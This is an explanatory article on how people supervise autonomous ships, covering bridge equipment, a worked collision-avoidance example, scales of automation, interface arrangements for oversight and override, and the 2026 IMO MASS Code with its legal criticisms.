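# Bridge displays and data interfaces for supervising autonomous ships

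## The ship's bridge, the autonomous ship and the supervisor's job

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The term comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, and covers everything from a crewed ferry with software that suggests course changes to a survey vessel with nobody aboard. This software, the autonomous navigation system, detects traffic, plans a course and speed, and proposes or carries out manoeuvres. A human supervisor still has to watch it and is responsible for intervening when it fails or meets something it cannot handle. Supervisors work on the ship's bridge or in a remote operations centre, a control room away from the ship from which they monitor or steer one or more vessels.

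In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) of the classification society ABS, which sets and checks technical standards for ships, describes an industry moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported ones. The IMO adopted a non-mandatory safety code for these ships in May 2026. Supervisors depend on screens, alerts, controls and the data links behind them, and most of this equipment derives from the ordinary ship's bridge.

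### The officer of the watch

On an ordinary merchant ship, the officer on duty, called the officer of the watch, represents the master and has primary responsibility for safe navigation and for following the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), a reprint of the international watchkeeping code by the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), sets out the officer's duties. The first is to keep a continuous lookout by sight, hearing and every other available means. A person on lookout may not have any other task that could interfere with it. By day the officer may be the sole lookout, but only after judging that weather, visibility and traffic make this safe, and if help can come to the bridge at once. The officer also checks course, position and speed at frequent intervals, takes compass bearings of approaching ships, and tests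 the autopilot manually at least once a watch.

The code's rules for officers on watch are also relevant when software steers the ship. Under the code, it is "highly dangerous" when using automatic steering to let a situation develop until an officer without assistance has to break off the lookout to take emergency action. If officers are due to change over during a manoeuvre to avoid a hazard, the relief must wait until the manoeuvre is complete. Before taking the watch, the relief must know the ship's position, the traffic nearby and the state of the equipment, and at night must wait until their eyes have adjusted to the dark. If software reaches its limit halfway through an encounter and an officer suddenly has to take over, that is the kind of handover the code forbids between two officers.

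Chapter V of SOLAS, the international convention on safety of life at sea, requires more bridge equipment on larger ships. In the Danish Maritime Authority's 2003 edition, ships built since July 2002 need a radar if they are of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) or more. Radar shows the range and bearing of other craft, buoys and coastline. Ships of 500 gross tonnage or more also need an automatic tracking aid, which follows radar targets so that the officer can judge the risk of collision. On ships of 10,000 or more, the aid must follow at least 20 targets and simulate a trial manoeuvre, in which the officer enters a possible change of course and, before making it, sees how it would change the way the ship passes each target.

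Ships use AIS, the automatic identification system, to broadcast their identity, type, position, course, speed and status by radio and to receive the same information from others, so a yacht without a transmitter never appears. Radar may also fail to detect small vessels and ice at an adequate range, and the COLREGs, as published by the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, require ships with radar to allow for this.

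ECDIS, the approved electronic chart display, shows the ship's position and route on the chart in real time. Under the 2003 rules, it was an optional substitute for paper charts. According to AMSA's *Electronic chart display and information system*, SOLAS now requires it on several classes of ship on international voyages. AMSA says it reduces workload, leaving the officer more time for the lookout.

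A heading control system, or autopilot, holds the ship on a compass heading. A track control system holds it on a planned line over the ground despite wind and current. SOLAS requires one or the other on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above. In dense traffic or poor visibility, the officer must be able to switch to hand steering immediately, with a qualified helmsperson available without delay.

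Many bridges combine these instruments in an integrated navigation system. *Towards a Cyber-Physical Range for the Integrated Navigation System (INS)* (2022) lists six tasks for this system: route planning, route monitoring, collision avoidance, data for controlling the ship's movement, display of status and sensor readings, and alert management. Officers who change ships still have to relearn their screens. British guidance in *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025) notes that the presentation of navigational information varies considerably between manufacturers, and says displays installed from July 2008 should follow a common IMO standard.

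### A crossing encounter

Suppose that own ship (what navigators call the ship they control) is heading north at 12 knots on open water in clear weather. Another ship, the target, is 3.5 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, heading west at 12 knots. Both ships run on engines. The target is 4.6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 049°, which puts it on own ship's starboard bow.

Two numbers sum up the danger. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the distance at which the ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Write r for the target's position relative to own ship and v for its velocity relative to own ship. After a time t the target lies at r + vt. Its distance is smallest when that vector stands at right angles to v, so that (r + vt)·v = 0. Solving for t gives

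TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

The vector r is (3.5, 3), with east first and north second. The target's velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so v is (−12, −12). Then r·v = −78 and |v|² = 288, so TCPA is 78/288 of an hour, or 16.25 minutes. The target is then 0.25 nautical miles east and 0.25 nautical miles south of own ship, so the CPA is about 0.35 nautical miles, or 650 metres.

The COLREGs don't give a figure for a safe distance, but they do specify which vessel must give way. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, Rule 15 requires the one with the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Here own ship must give way, and if nothing changes it will cross the target's bow half a mile off, which the rule is meant to prevent. Rule 16 calls for early and substantial action, and Rule 8 for a change large enough that the other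 vessel can readily see it. The target must hold its course and speed at first, but it may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that own ship is not taking appropriate action.

The natural manoeuvre is to turn to starboard and pass behind the target. The table shows the effect of a 30-degree turn made at three different times, assuming for simplicity that the ship turns instantly and keeps its speed.

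| Minutes elapsed | Range (nautical miles) | Bearing of target | CPA if own ship turns 30° to starboard now (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 049° | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 051° | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 056° | 0.12 |

If the supervisor notices only after ten minutes, the moderate turn looks correct but brings the ships closer than holding course would. The turn leaves 0.12 nautical miles between them, or about 215 metres, compared with 0.35 nautical miles on the original course. A 90-degree turn at that point would still increase the distance to one mile. The risk is hard to judge from the bearing with the naked eye, since the bearing changes by only seven degrees in those ten minutes. Rule 7 treats a bearing that does not appreciably change as a sign of collision risk and requires the officer to assume that the risk exists where there is doubt.

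The crossing rule would not apply if fog hid the ships from each other, because it covers only vessels in sight of one another. Under Rule 3, this means that one can observe the other visually. In restricted visibility neither ship has priority. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge the risk for itself and act in ample time. As far as possible, it must avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. Rule 3's wording leaves open whether a camera image on a screen ashore counts as sight.

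### What the autonomous navigation system takes over

An autopilot holds the heading it is given, so it would hold north through the whole encounter. An autonomous navigation system also works out how to manoeuvre. It finds the target by combining radar, AIS and cameras, computes the CPA, classifies the encounter as a crossing in which own ship gives way, and selects a turn. It then either proposes the turn to a person or sends it to the rudder and engine. Most current products only propose manoeuvres. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* places most recent ventures in "assisted navigation", which supports the bridge team. The shipowner Polaris, however, is evaluating an unmanned bridge for the open ocean.

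The usual argument for automating these decisions is that human error causes accidents, though estimates of its share depend heavily on what the analyst counts. The paper on integrated navigation systems cites 54% for 1,801 marine accidents between 2014 and 2019, with equipment failure at 28%. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, cite 89–96% for collisions. Neither figure can be used to predict what happens when the same people move from navigating to supervising, because supervisors make different mistakes from navigators.

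Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies, divide the remote operator's work into monitoring, supervision, intervention and direct control. In remote control mode, the operator handles the ship in real time. In remote supervision mode, the operator watches and steps in only when needed. They divide this second mode into two roles. A backup operator evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive-control operator stays on standby until the system explicitly requests help.

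In the crossing encounter, that difference could decide the outcome. The backup operator can look at the target when it is 4.6 nautical miles away, check that the software has detected it, and judge whether a turn will come soon enough. The operator on standby may not learn of the target until the software gets into difficulty. If that happens ten minutes in, the target is 1.8 miles away, about six minutes remain, and the 30-degree turn no longer helps.

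Some of the supervisor's remaining work is plain seamanship. If the target turned out to be trawling, own ship would have to keep clear of it under Rule 18, even if it came from the port side. A supervisor who recognises fishing gear in a camera picture can catch a mistake that a correct CPA would not show.

### Two kinds of interface

Engineers use the word "interface" for two things that are often confused. The data interface is the set of channels and message formats through which the ship or simulator, the displays and the controls exchange data. The human-machine interface is the set of screens, sounds and controls a person uses to monitor and command the system. A remote centre can have an excellent data interface and a poor human-machine interface, or the reverse.

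A fault in the data interface can lead a supervisor to the wrong conclusion even when the screen is well designed and the supervisor reads it correctly. For example, the target's position may reach the screen two minutes late while own ship's position is current. At 12 knots, the target has moved 0.4 nautical miles in that time, more than the distance at which the ships will pass. A display that computes the CPA from the late position shows 0.64 nautical miles instead of 0.35.

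A fault in the human-machine interface doesn't change the data, but it can keep the supervisor from seeing or understanding it. For example, the CPA of 0.35 is correct but is on a page that nobody has open, or the supervisor cannot tell whether the software is carrying out its planned turn or waiting for approval. SOLAS already guards against a simple form of this confusion on conventional bridges by requiring equipment with alternative modes of operation to indicate the mode in use. Similarly, a supervisor who presses the right button still needs a link that carries the command to the rudder, and needs to see that the rudder has moved.

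### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Navigational Operations towards Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Wu, 2022) uses the term broadly, for people who take part in navigation at various levels of intervention and from various places. This covers any arrangement in which a person takes part in, approves or can override the system's decisions.

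Many writers on automation draw a narrower distinction. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act without them, so the software proposes the starboard turn and waits for approval. A person is on the loop if the software makes the turn by itself while they watch and can stop it. If the supervisor does nothing, own ship holds its course in the first case and follows the software's plan, good or bad, in the second.

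"Out of the loop" can describe a design in which no person takes part in the decision. In human factors research, it more often describes a supervisor who formally has authority but has lost track of what the system is doing, and who can therefore still override the system but has no basis for deciding when to.

Losing track is a loss of situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, such as a ship on bearing 049° at 4.6 nautical miles, heading west. Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the ship is crossing from starboard and own ship must give way. Level 3 is foreseeing what comes next, which here is that the ships will pass a third of a mile apart in 16 minutes unless own ship turns. A supervisor can have Level 1 without the other two, and a display full of accurate symbols may produce only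 Level 1.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three levels of situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where the nearest ship is, which vessel gives way and how close they will pass. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record, so the score does not depend on how confident the participant feels. However, SAGAT measures what people know at the freeze, and someone who knows the right answer may still react too late.

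The other common instrument, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), is a questionnaire about perceived workload. After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they performed, and their effort and frustration. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by how much each one mattered to the participant. A low score can mean that the display is good, or that the supervisor has so little to do that their attention has drifted. Experiments that pair NASA-TLX with SAGAT are more likely to distinguish between the two.

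### From MUNIN to today's control rooms

The European project MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), which ran from 2012 to 2015, defined much of the supervisor's job as it is now understood. It worked out how a bulk carrier might cross the ocean with nobody aboard while operators watched from a shore control centre, each monitoring up to six ships. Zhang and colleagues credit MUNIN with findings on remote operators' workload and display designs that the project validated within its own framework.

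Moving the watch ashore made supervision depend more on displays. An officer on the bridge can look up from the ECDIS and out of the window, hear the engine and feel the ship heel in a turn, but an operator ashore has only what the designers chose to transmit and show. Six ships also produce far more information than one person can follow, so the designers have to decide what to leave out.

Current systems handle this by showing little until something happens. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, July 2026) describes a design from the SEAMLESS project in which the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information from several ships. When a ship runs into difficulty, an alert sounds and the screens switch to the full overview that operators now have for Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed survey vessel. If several ships have trouble at once, another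 crew takes over some of them. That crew would be taking over a ship already in difficulty, much like the mid-manoeuvre relief that the watchkeeping code rules out. Cargo ships are further behind. The electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people aboard while it awaited final approval.

Survey and surveillance companies already work this way. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which the company Ocean Infinity oversees several uncrewed vessels from one onshore centre, where operators intervene when required. In Singapore, the survey company OMS opened a centre in September 2026 and employs certified master mariners as its pilots, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). These are companies'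 descriptions of their own operations, and they establish that the arrangement exists but not how well an operator copes when two ships need help at the same time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reported no known published demonstration, as of December 2025, of one operator robustly supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

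## Levels of automation and the oversight each requires

The information and controls a supervisor needs depend on which decisions the software makes without human approval. Regulators and researchers grade this on several scales, which can rank the same ship differently. A ship that someone steers by hand from shore is at degree three of four on the IMO's scale, but at or near the bottom of a scale that measures only automation.

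### Degrees, categories and stages

The IMO's scale has four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree one: the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board operate and control it.
- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, but seafarers on board can take over.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, and nobody is on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

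This scale uses one number to describe both where the people are and who decides. Degrees two and three differ only in whether anyone is aboard, while degree four specifies who decides but not whether there is a crew. Suppose that in the crossing encounter an officer is on the bridge and the software will turn the ship to starboard unless the officer objects. The ship has seafarers and decision support, as in degree one, but its software also makes its own decisions, as in degree four, so a designer can't tell from either degree whether the screen needs a veto button.

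The marine insurer West P&I explains in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that the IMO drew up its degrees of autonomy to review how existing conventions would apply to autonomous ships. The degrees are not mandatory. The shipowners' association BIMCO adds in *Autonomous Ships* that they are not a hierarchy and that a ship can operate at more than one degree during a voyage.

Some human factors researchers sort ships by the person's task rather than location. Their four categories are a person who navigates with traditional tools, a person who navigates with advanced decision support, a person who supervises a ship that navigates itself, and no person at all. The officer with the veto clearly belongs in the supervising category, but so do an officer who must approve every turn and an operator who hears nothing until an alert sounds, and the three need different screens. Location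 also matters in practice, because an officer on the bridge can check the software's picture by looking out of the window.

The American engineer Thomas Sheridan's older scale separates these cases. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean reproduces its ten levels in a paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). At level 3 the computer suggests one option, which the person need not follow. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 upwards it does the whole job, and the levels differ only in what it reports afterwards. At level 9 it decides what to tell the person, which would leave a supervisor with no independent way to check it.

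Sheridan's scale gives the whole job one number. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the job into four stages and graded each separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the crossing encounter, acquisition is finding the target with radar, AIS and cameras. Analysis is computing a CPA of 0.35 nautical miles and recognising that own ship must give way. Choosing an action means deciding on a 30-degree turn to starboard, and carrying it out means moving the rudder. A ship can have high automation in the first two stages and none in the last two, which roughly describes a modern bridge with a decision support product. The four stages are also a natural set of layers for a display.

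Rødseth criticises this way of grading automation on two grounds. First, it is based on the assumption that someone is always active or on standby somewhere in the chain, so it cannot show how long the supervisor may be away. Second, as automation increases, the person's share of the work moves towards the end of the chain, further from the sensors. Rødseth argues that this distance may itself cause supervisors' loss of awareness. The paper proposes stacking the automation in layers instead, so that the person supervises the upper layers and keeps access to the sensor data. Rødseth acknowledges that the paper offers no experiment to show that this works better.

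### Constrained autonomy

The supervisor of a merchant ship may have nothing to do for weeks and then need to respond quickly, which scales for cars don't account for. For a shipowner deciding how many people to employ, the useful question is whether anybody has to be at the controls right now. Rødseth therefore describes ship autonomy by three factors. The first is the degree of automation. The second is the complexity of the operation, since even a device with a simple task, such as a thermostat, can be fully automatic. The third is the presence of operators, graded separately for the ship and the shore: nobody, someone who can be called, someone at the controls but not steering, or someone steering.

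Automation itself has five degrees:

- DA0, operator controlled: a person is at the controls and aware of the situation at all times.
- DA1, automatic: functions such as automatic crossing or berthing run by themselves, and the operator judges how long it is safe to be away.
- DA2, partial autonomy: the software does more, but nobody has defined where its abilities end, so the operator still has to judge.
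- DA3, constrained autonomy: designers have set limits, and the software detects when it is about to exceed them and calls the operator in time.
- DA4, full autonomy: the software handles everything within the ship's intended operation, including entry into a safe state, without a person.

Rødseth recommends avoiding DA2 in most cases. It costs more than DA1 and saves no crew, because a person who doesn't know when the software will fail has to stay close by anyway. The paper also maps these degrees loosely onto Sheridan's levels. It places DA1 and DA2 at level 5, where the computer waits for approval, although it defines both as letting the ship steer without approval while a person decides how closely to watch.

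Constrained autonomy has an exact condition. Let *O* be the set of all situations in which the ship should be able to operate, covering traffic, weather, visibility, communications and the failures that designers anticipate. Divide *O* into *O*<sub>AC</sub>, which the automation can handle, and *O*<sub>OE</sub>, which only an operator can. Everything outside *O* is fallback territory. Let *T*<sub>OCL</sub> be the longest time the ship waits for an operator before it enters a fallback state by itself, and let *L*(*s*) be the time that situation *s* can safely last with nobody acting. Then for every *s* in *O*<sub>OE</sub> that the ship can reach directly from *O*<sub>AC</sub>,

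*L*(*s*) > *T*<sub>OCL</sub>

Whenever the ship enters a situation the software can't handle, the time left to respond safely must be longer than the time the operator is allowed for responding.

The crossing encounter shows how much hangs on the function *L*. Suppose the software tracks the target but cannot tell what kind of vessel it is, so the decision falls to a person, and the company wants ships to pass at least half a mile apart. If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard after *t* minutes, the CPA in nautical miles is about

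0.85 − 0.073*t*

and it drops below half a mile at 4.8 minutes. With a *T*<sub>OCL</sub> of three minutes, the alert has to sound before 1.8 minutes, while the target is still 4.1 miles away. If the designers assume a 90-degree turn instead, the CPA is 3 − 0.2*t*. That stays above half a mile until 12.5 minutes, so the alert could wait until the target is 1.9 miles away. Both designs satisfy the condition. The second only works if the operator comes back to the bridge and immediately orders a drastic turn, which a designer cannot take for granted. (Both figures assume that the ship turns instantly, and a loaded ship would need the alert earlier.)

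Constraints also help with testing. No test programme can cover every combination of traffic, weather and failure, and if engineers train a collision avoidance system by deep learning, they can't say in advance where its abilities end. Constraints let them exclude the rarest cases from what the software handles and test the rest more thoroughly. Rødseth is unsure how easy such limits will be to define. Detection limits look manageable, for instance a given object size at a given visibility. Limits on collision avoidance might use the number of ships nearby and their distance.

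The paper doesn't discuss a drawback for the operator, who now has to handle every case too rare for the software to learn. The operator gets these cases at short notice and, because they are rare, has little practice with them. Rødseth thinks it reasonable to expect fewer human factors problems under constrained autonomy, but neither he nor his team had studied this.

### Five arrangements and what each one needs

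A designer has to translate any of these scales into screens and controls, as the table does for five arrangements. A ship can use several arrangements at once, for example track-keeping by exception and collision avoidance by approval.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the supervisor must see | Controls that must be live | Which way data flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The person, who also steers | Traffic, CPA and TCPA, the suggested turn and the passing distance it would give | Ordinary steering and engine controls | From sensors to software to screen; the software sends nothing to the rudder |
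| Approval before action | The person, on the software's proposal | The proposal, its expected result, how long it stays valid, and that the ship is waiting | Approve, reject or amend; manual steering | Proposal to the supervisor, approval back, then command to the rudder and confirmation to the screen |
| Action unless vetoed | The software, unless the person objects in time | The plan, the time left to object, and what the ship will do after a veto | Veto, a choice of other manoeuvres, manual steering | Plan and countdown to the supervisor; any veto back before the countdown ends |
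| Remote steering | The person ashore | Surroundings, heading, speed, actual rudder and engine response, age of the data, state of the link | Helm and engine from ashore; a command to enter the fallback state | Continuously in both directions |
| Supervision by exception | The software within its limits, the person beyond them | In routine, that the ship is within its limits; after an alert, the whole situation and the time left | Override at all times; full steering after takeover | A summary to the supervisor, full data after an alert, commands back only if the person steps in |

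In the crossing encounter, a system that only gives advice suggests a turn to 030° with a passing distance of 0.85 miles, and the officer decides whether to make the turn. The software cannot move the ship, so a bad suggestion does harm only if the officer follows it. A more likely problem is satisficing, human factors researchers' term for accepting a solution that meets the minimum instead of looking for a better one. A 45-degree turn would leave 1.4 miles between the ships, but an officer with an acceptable answer already on the screen may not work that out.

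If the software needs approval for a turn, each minute the supervisor spends deciding reduces the passing distance by about 135 metres. After 6.8 minutes, the proposed turn would bring the ships closer than holding course would, and at 11.6 minutes it would put them on a collision course. Leaving the approve button lit for the original proposal is therefore dangerous, so the software has to recompute the plan or withdraw it.

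Under a veto arrangement, the ship turns unless the supervisor vetoes the manoeuvre. With a two-minute countdown, the passing distance is 0.70 miles, which is fine if the turn itself is safe. But suppose the new heading leads towards a drifting yacht the software hasn't detected, and the supervisor sees it on the camera and vetoes the turn. Own ship now misses the yacht but continues north and will cross the target's bow, with a passing distance of 0.35 miles. Because the veto doesn't resolve the original conflict with the target, the screen has to offer another manoeuvre along with the veto.

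If the link fails, a ship that needs the supervisor's approval to turn holds course, but a ship that turns unless the supervisor vetoes it will turn even after a veto is sent. A supervisor ashore who can veto therefore needs to know that the link works before the countdown starts.

Remote steering depends on the link throughout, because the operator turns the ship, watches the heading change and corrects. If the link fails, the ship needs a fallback, and which one is safe depends on when the failure happens. For example, if the link fails after five minutes and the ship stops, the target ship passes two miles ahead. If it fails after fifteen, stopping would be worse than carrying on, because it would leave own ship on the target's track with the target half a mile off and two and a half minutes away.

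In supervision by exception, software that works correctly turns the ship at the start, passes the target at 0.85 miles and reports nothing unusual, so the supervisor may never learn about the target. If the software can't classify the target, it raises an alert. If it never detects the target, or wrongly identifies it as the vessel that should give way, it raises no alert and own ship holds course. Supervision by exception therefore protects only against failures the software can detect. A supervisor who should also catch other failures has to check the traffic before any alert, so the arrangement saves much less time.

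### The MASS Code

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) at its 13 to 22 May 2026 session, and the Code took effect on a voluntary basis on 1 July. It covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS and any remote operations centre that works with them, but excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage. The committee also invited governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, which matters because many of the uncrewed vessels now at work are small survey craft.

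More automation brings a ship under the Code only if the technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. The Code then applies to each such function, even if people are aboard to do everything else. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, must also find that compliance with the existing rules is impracticable or insufficient.

The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, with entry into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, 2026). Before then, governments and companies will collect data in an experience-building phase. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the IMO to finalise a framework for that phase at the committee's December 2026 session. The classification society DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date for entry into force and notes that the committee may revisit it (*IMO MSC 111*, 2026). The IMO can also adopt the mandatory version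 before the experience-building phase is complete.

### Modes and envelopes instead of degrees

The adopted text of the IMO Code uses "modes of operation" and does not mention the four degrees. A mode describes whether a ship's functions run autonomously or remotely, and with or without people on board. For each mode, the owner has to describe which functions are autonomous or remote, whether a person or software performs them, who supervises them, where each of these is located, and who else takes part. The record attached to the ship's certificate has a table for each phase of the voyage, with separate columns for who performs a function and who supervises it, which the degrees combine.

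Navigation alone has four parts in the Code, each of which can have its own mode: voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collision and grounding, and carrying out and monitoring the route. The Code's definition of a "control action" also includes the stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action.

Shipping Australia (2026), an industry association, reads the Code the same way. It argues that a degree label makes autonomy look more fixed than it is, because one function can be autonomous while another is controlled remotely and a third still needs people on board.

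Each system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which covers what its systems and people can and cannot do together. If fog comes down during the crossing encounter and the cameras can no longer identify the target, the camera system has left its design domain. If radar and a watching operator can still handle the traffic, the ship remains within its envelope, in what the IMO Code calls a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves the envelope and must enter a predefined fallback state, with contingency plans for anything worse.

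Under the Code, autonomous systems should be able to detect whether they are within their design domain, which is very close to the first half of constrained autonomy. The second half is that the operator has enough time. The Code states that crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility, but it gives no figure or formula like Rødseth's for what counts as ample.

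Engineers now have to set such limits. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, an October 2026 article for the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, Liam Talbot calls the design domain the clearest example of the difficulty, since almost every other requirement depends on it. Engineers must decide which measurements define the boundary, how the ship detects that it is approaching it, and what evidence shows that the fallback is safe. Talbot considers these questions demanding for a coastal survey vessel and considerably harder for a harbour tug among crewed traffic. He still defends the Code for setting goals without prescribing equipment, because the ships vary so much and the technology is changing quickly.

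### What oversight means in the Code

Under the IMO Code, the people responsible for the ship, on board or ashore, should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. These duties apply in every mode, so a ship that avoids collisions by itself still needs someone who can perform them.

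A chapter on software turns the duties into requirements for the interface. Information has to be accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous. Operators need timely indicators of task status so that they can verify the system's behaviour at any time. They must be able to take over or adjust that behaviour quickly enough to minimise risk, and they need understandable feedback when they do. In the crossing encounter, a screen that shows only "collision avoidance active" would fail because the supervisor couldn't tell whether the software had found the target or whether its turn would leave enough room.

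Under a separate clause, the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control, and able to give a person control immediately. The independence criterion rules out a software button that runs through the same computer as those systems, because it would not work if the computer froze. A person who takes control immediately may still need time to understand the situation, which is why there is a separate requirement for ample time.

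Operators at a remote centre should know the state of the link to the ship, which systems they can control, and which location has control. Two locations must never have control at the same time, and both the ship and the centre must display which one has it. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

The verification duty is the weakest of the three because "as appropriate" could mean checking every planned turn or looking at a sample afterwards, and the text doesn't specify which. This hardly matters under an approval arrangement, since approving is a form of verifying, but in supervision by exception it determines whether anyone looks at the target at 4.6 miles. The Code is firmer about voyage plans. The autonomous navigation system may not use or modify a plan it has received until the master has approved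 it.

Every ship must have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore, but if anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time. A master who takes over at a remote centre should have enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking responsibility. This extends the old rule for relieving officers, at least to planned handovers.

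The Code requires ships to comply with the COLREGs as they stand, so it does not settle whether a vessel seen on a camera image ashore counts as being in sight. If it doesn't, own ship might have no duty to give way in the crossing encounter when nobody is aboard, even in clear weather.

### Legal criticisms and replies

Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that a rule requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. Friedman also questions whether a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code. The Code's final text was not yet public, so Friedman worked from an advanced draft.

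The adopted definition weakens this objection. In the IMO Code, "autonomous" describes processes or equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Software can make the starboard turn by itself while a person retains the power to stop it, just as an autopilot steers while an officer stands next to it. Friedman is right, though, that the Code doesn't allow for a ship that nobody oversees, so it doesn't cover degree four if that means a ship without a supervisor. The Code states that operation without any human interaction has limitations, and people are expected to be "always" able and prepared to take over.

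Friedman also takes the requirement for minimum manning on board as a sign that full autonomy is out of reach, but the adopted text lets the flag state meet the minimum with onboard crew, remote operators or both. The Code partly settles her related question of whether a remote centre could run on software without people. The "agent" that performs or supervises a control action can be a human or a computer, but a remote operator is by definition a qualified person, and the master is human. Software ashore may therefore perform control actions and do some of the supervising, but people must remain responsible.

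Other objections concern the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial waters, but they lose it if they gather information to the detriment of the country's security or interfere with its communications. An autonomous ship films its surroundings continuously and may send the footage to another country. Friedman warns that even unintended collection could make passage non-innocent, and that the Code mostly covers threats to the ship's systems and barely addresses threats those systems pose to others. A ship's defenders could answer that the convention refers to acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering, a description that hardly fits a collision avoidance camera. However, the coastal state makes the first judgement, and the Code gives it little guidance.

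The convention defines pollution as something that people introduce into the sea, so Friedman asks whether a spill caused by an autonomous ship would count. This problem looks less serious, because the definition includes substances that people introduce "directly or indirectly", and a company that sends an oil-fuelled ship to sea with software in charge is at least an indirect cause. Friedman suggests that keeping people in the Code might resolve the problem.

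DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* states that remote control and autonomy change how people exercise responsibility but do not remove it. That works well for the master of one ship. It is less convincing where the ship flies one country's flag and the operator sits in another, since the flag state has a duty to exercise effective control over its ships. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* records that the Legal Committee found no legal obstacles to modelling the rules for remote centres on existing safety management rules, and that it left concerns about flag state oversight until real cases arise. The Code now requires a centre to hold a certificate for each ship it operates, so a flag state can refuse or withdraw one, but the flag state still has no police powers in the country where the control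 room is located.

### A bridge that is empty only in mid-ocean

A June 2026 project shows why labelling each ship with one level of automation doesn't work. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), ABS, Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the autonomous navigation company Avikus agreed to study an ore carrier of Polaris's 325,000-tonne class whose bridge would be empty for part of the voyage. The crew would stay on board, leaving the bridge only under defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage, and returning when those conditions end.

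The partners have agreed on a concept study, so no such ship is sailing yet. The table uses Rødseth's degrees of automation to show how a voyage might run.

| Part of the voyage | Officer | Arrangement | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Steering or directing the helm | Advice only | DA0 |
| Coastal waters | On the bridge, watching | Approval or veto | DA1 |
| Open ocean, within limits | Elsewhere on board, on call | Supervision by exception | DA3 |
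| Another ship comes within the set range | Back on the bridge | Approval, then advice only if needed | DA1 or DA0 |

This ship would be at degree one on the IMO's old scale in port, but would fit degrees one and four equally poorly in mid-ocean, when the software decides and the crew is still aboard. Under the Code, the ship changes mode between phases, and the owner must document the criteria and procedure for each change. The bridge display must also change. An officer who walks in after an alert immediately needs the target, the time left and the software's current plan, and needs to know whether the ship is still steering itself.

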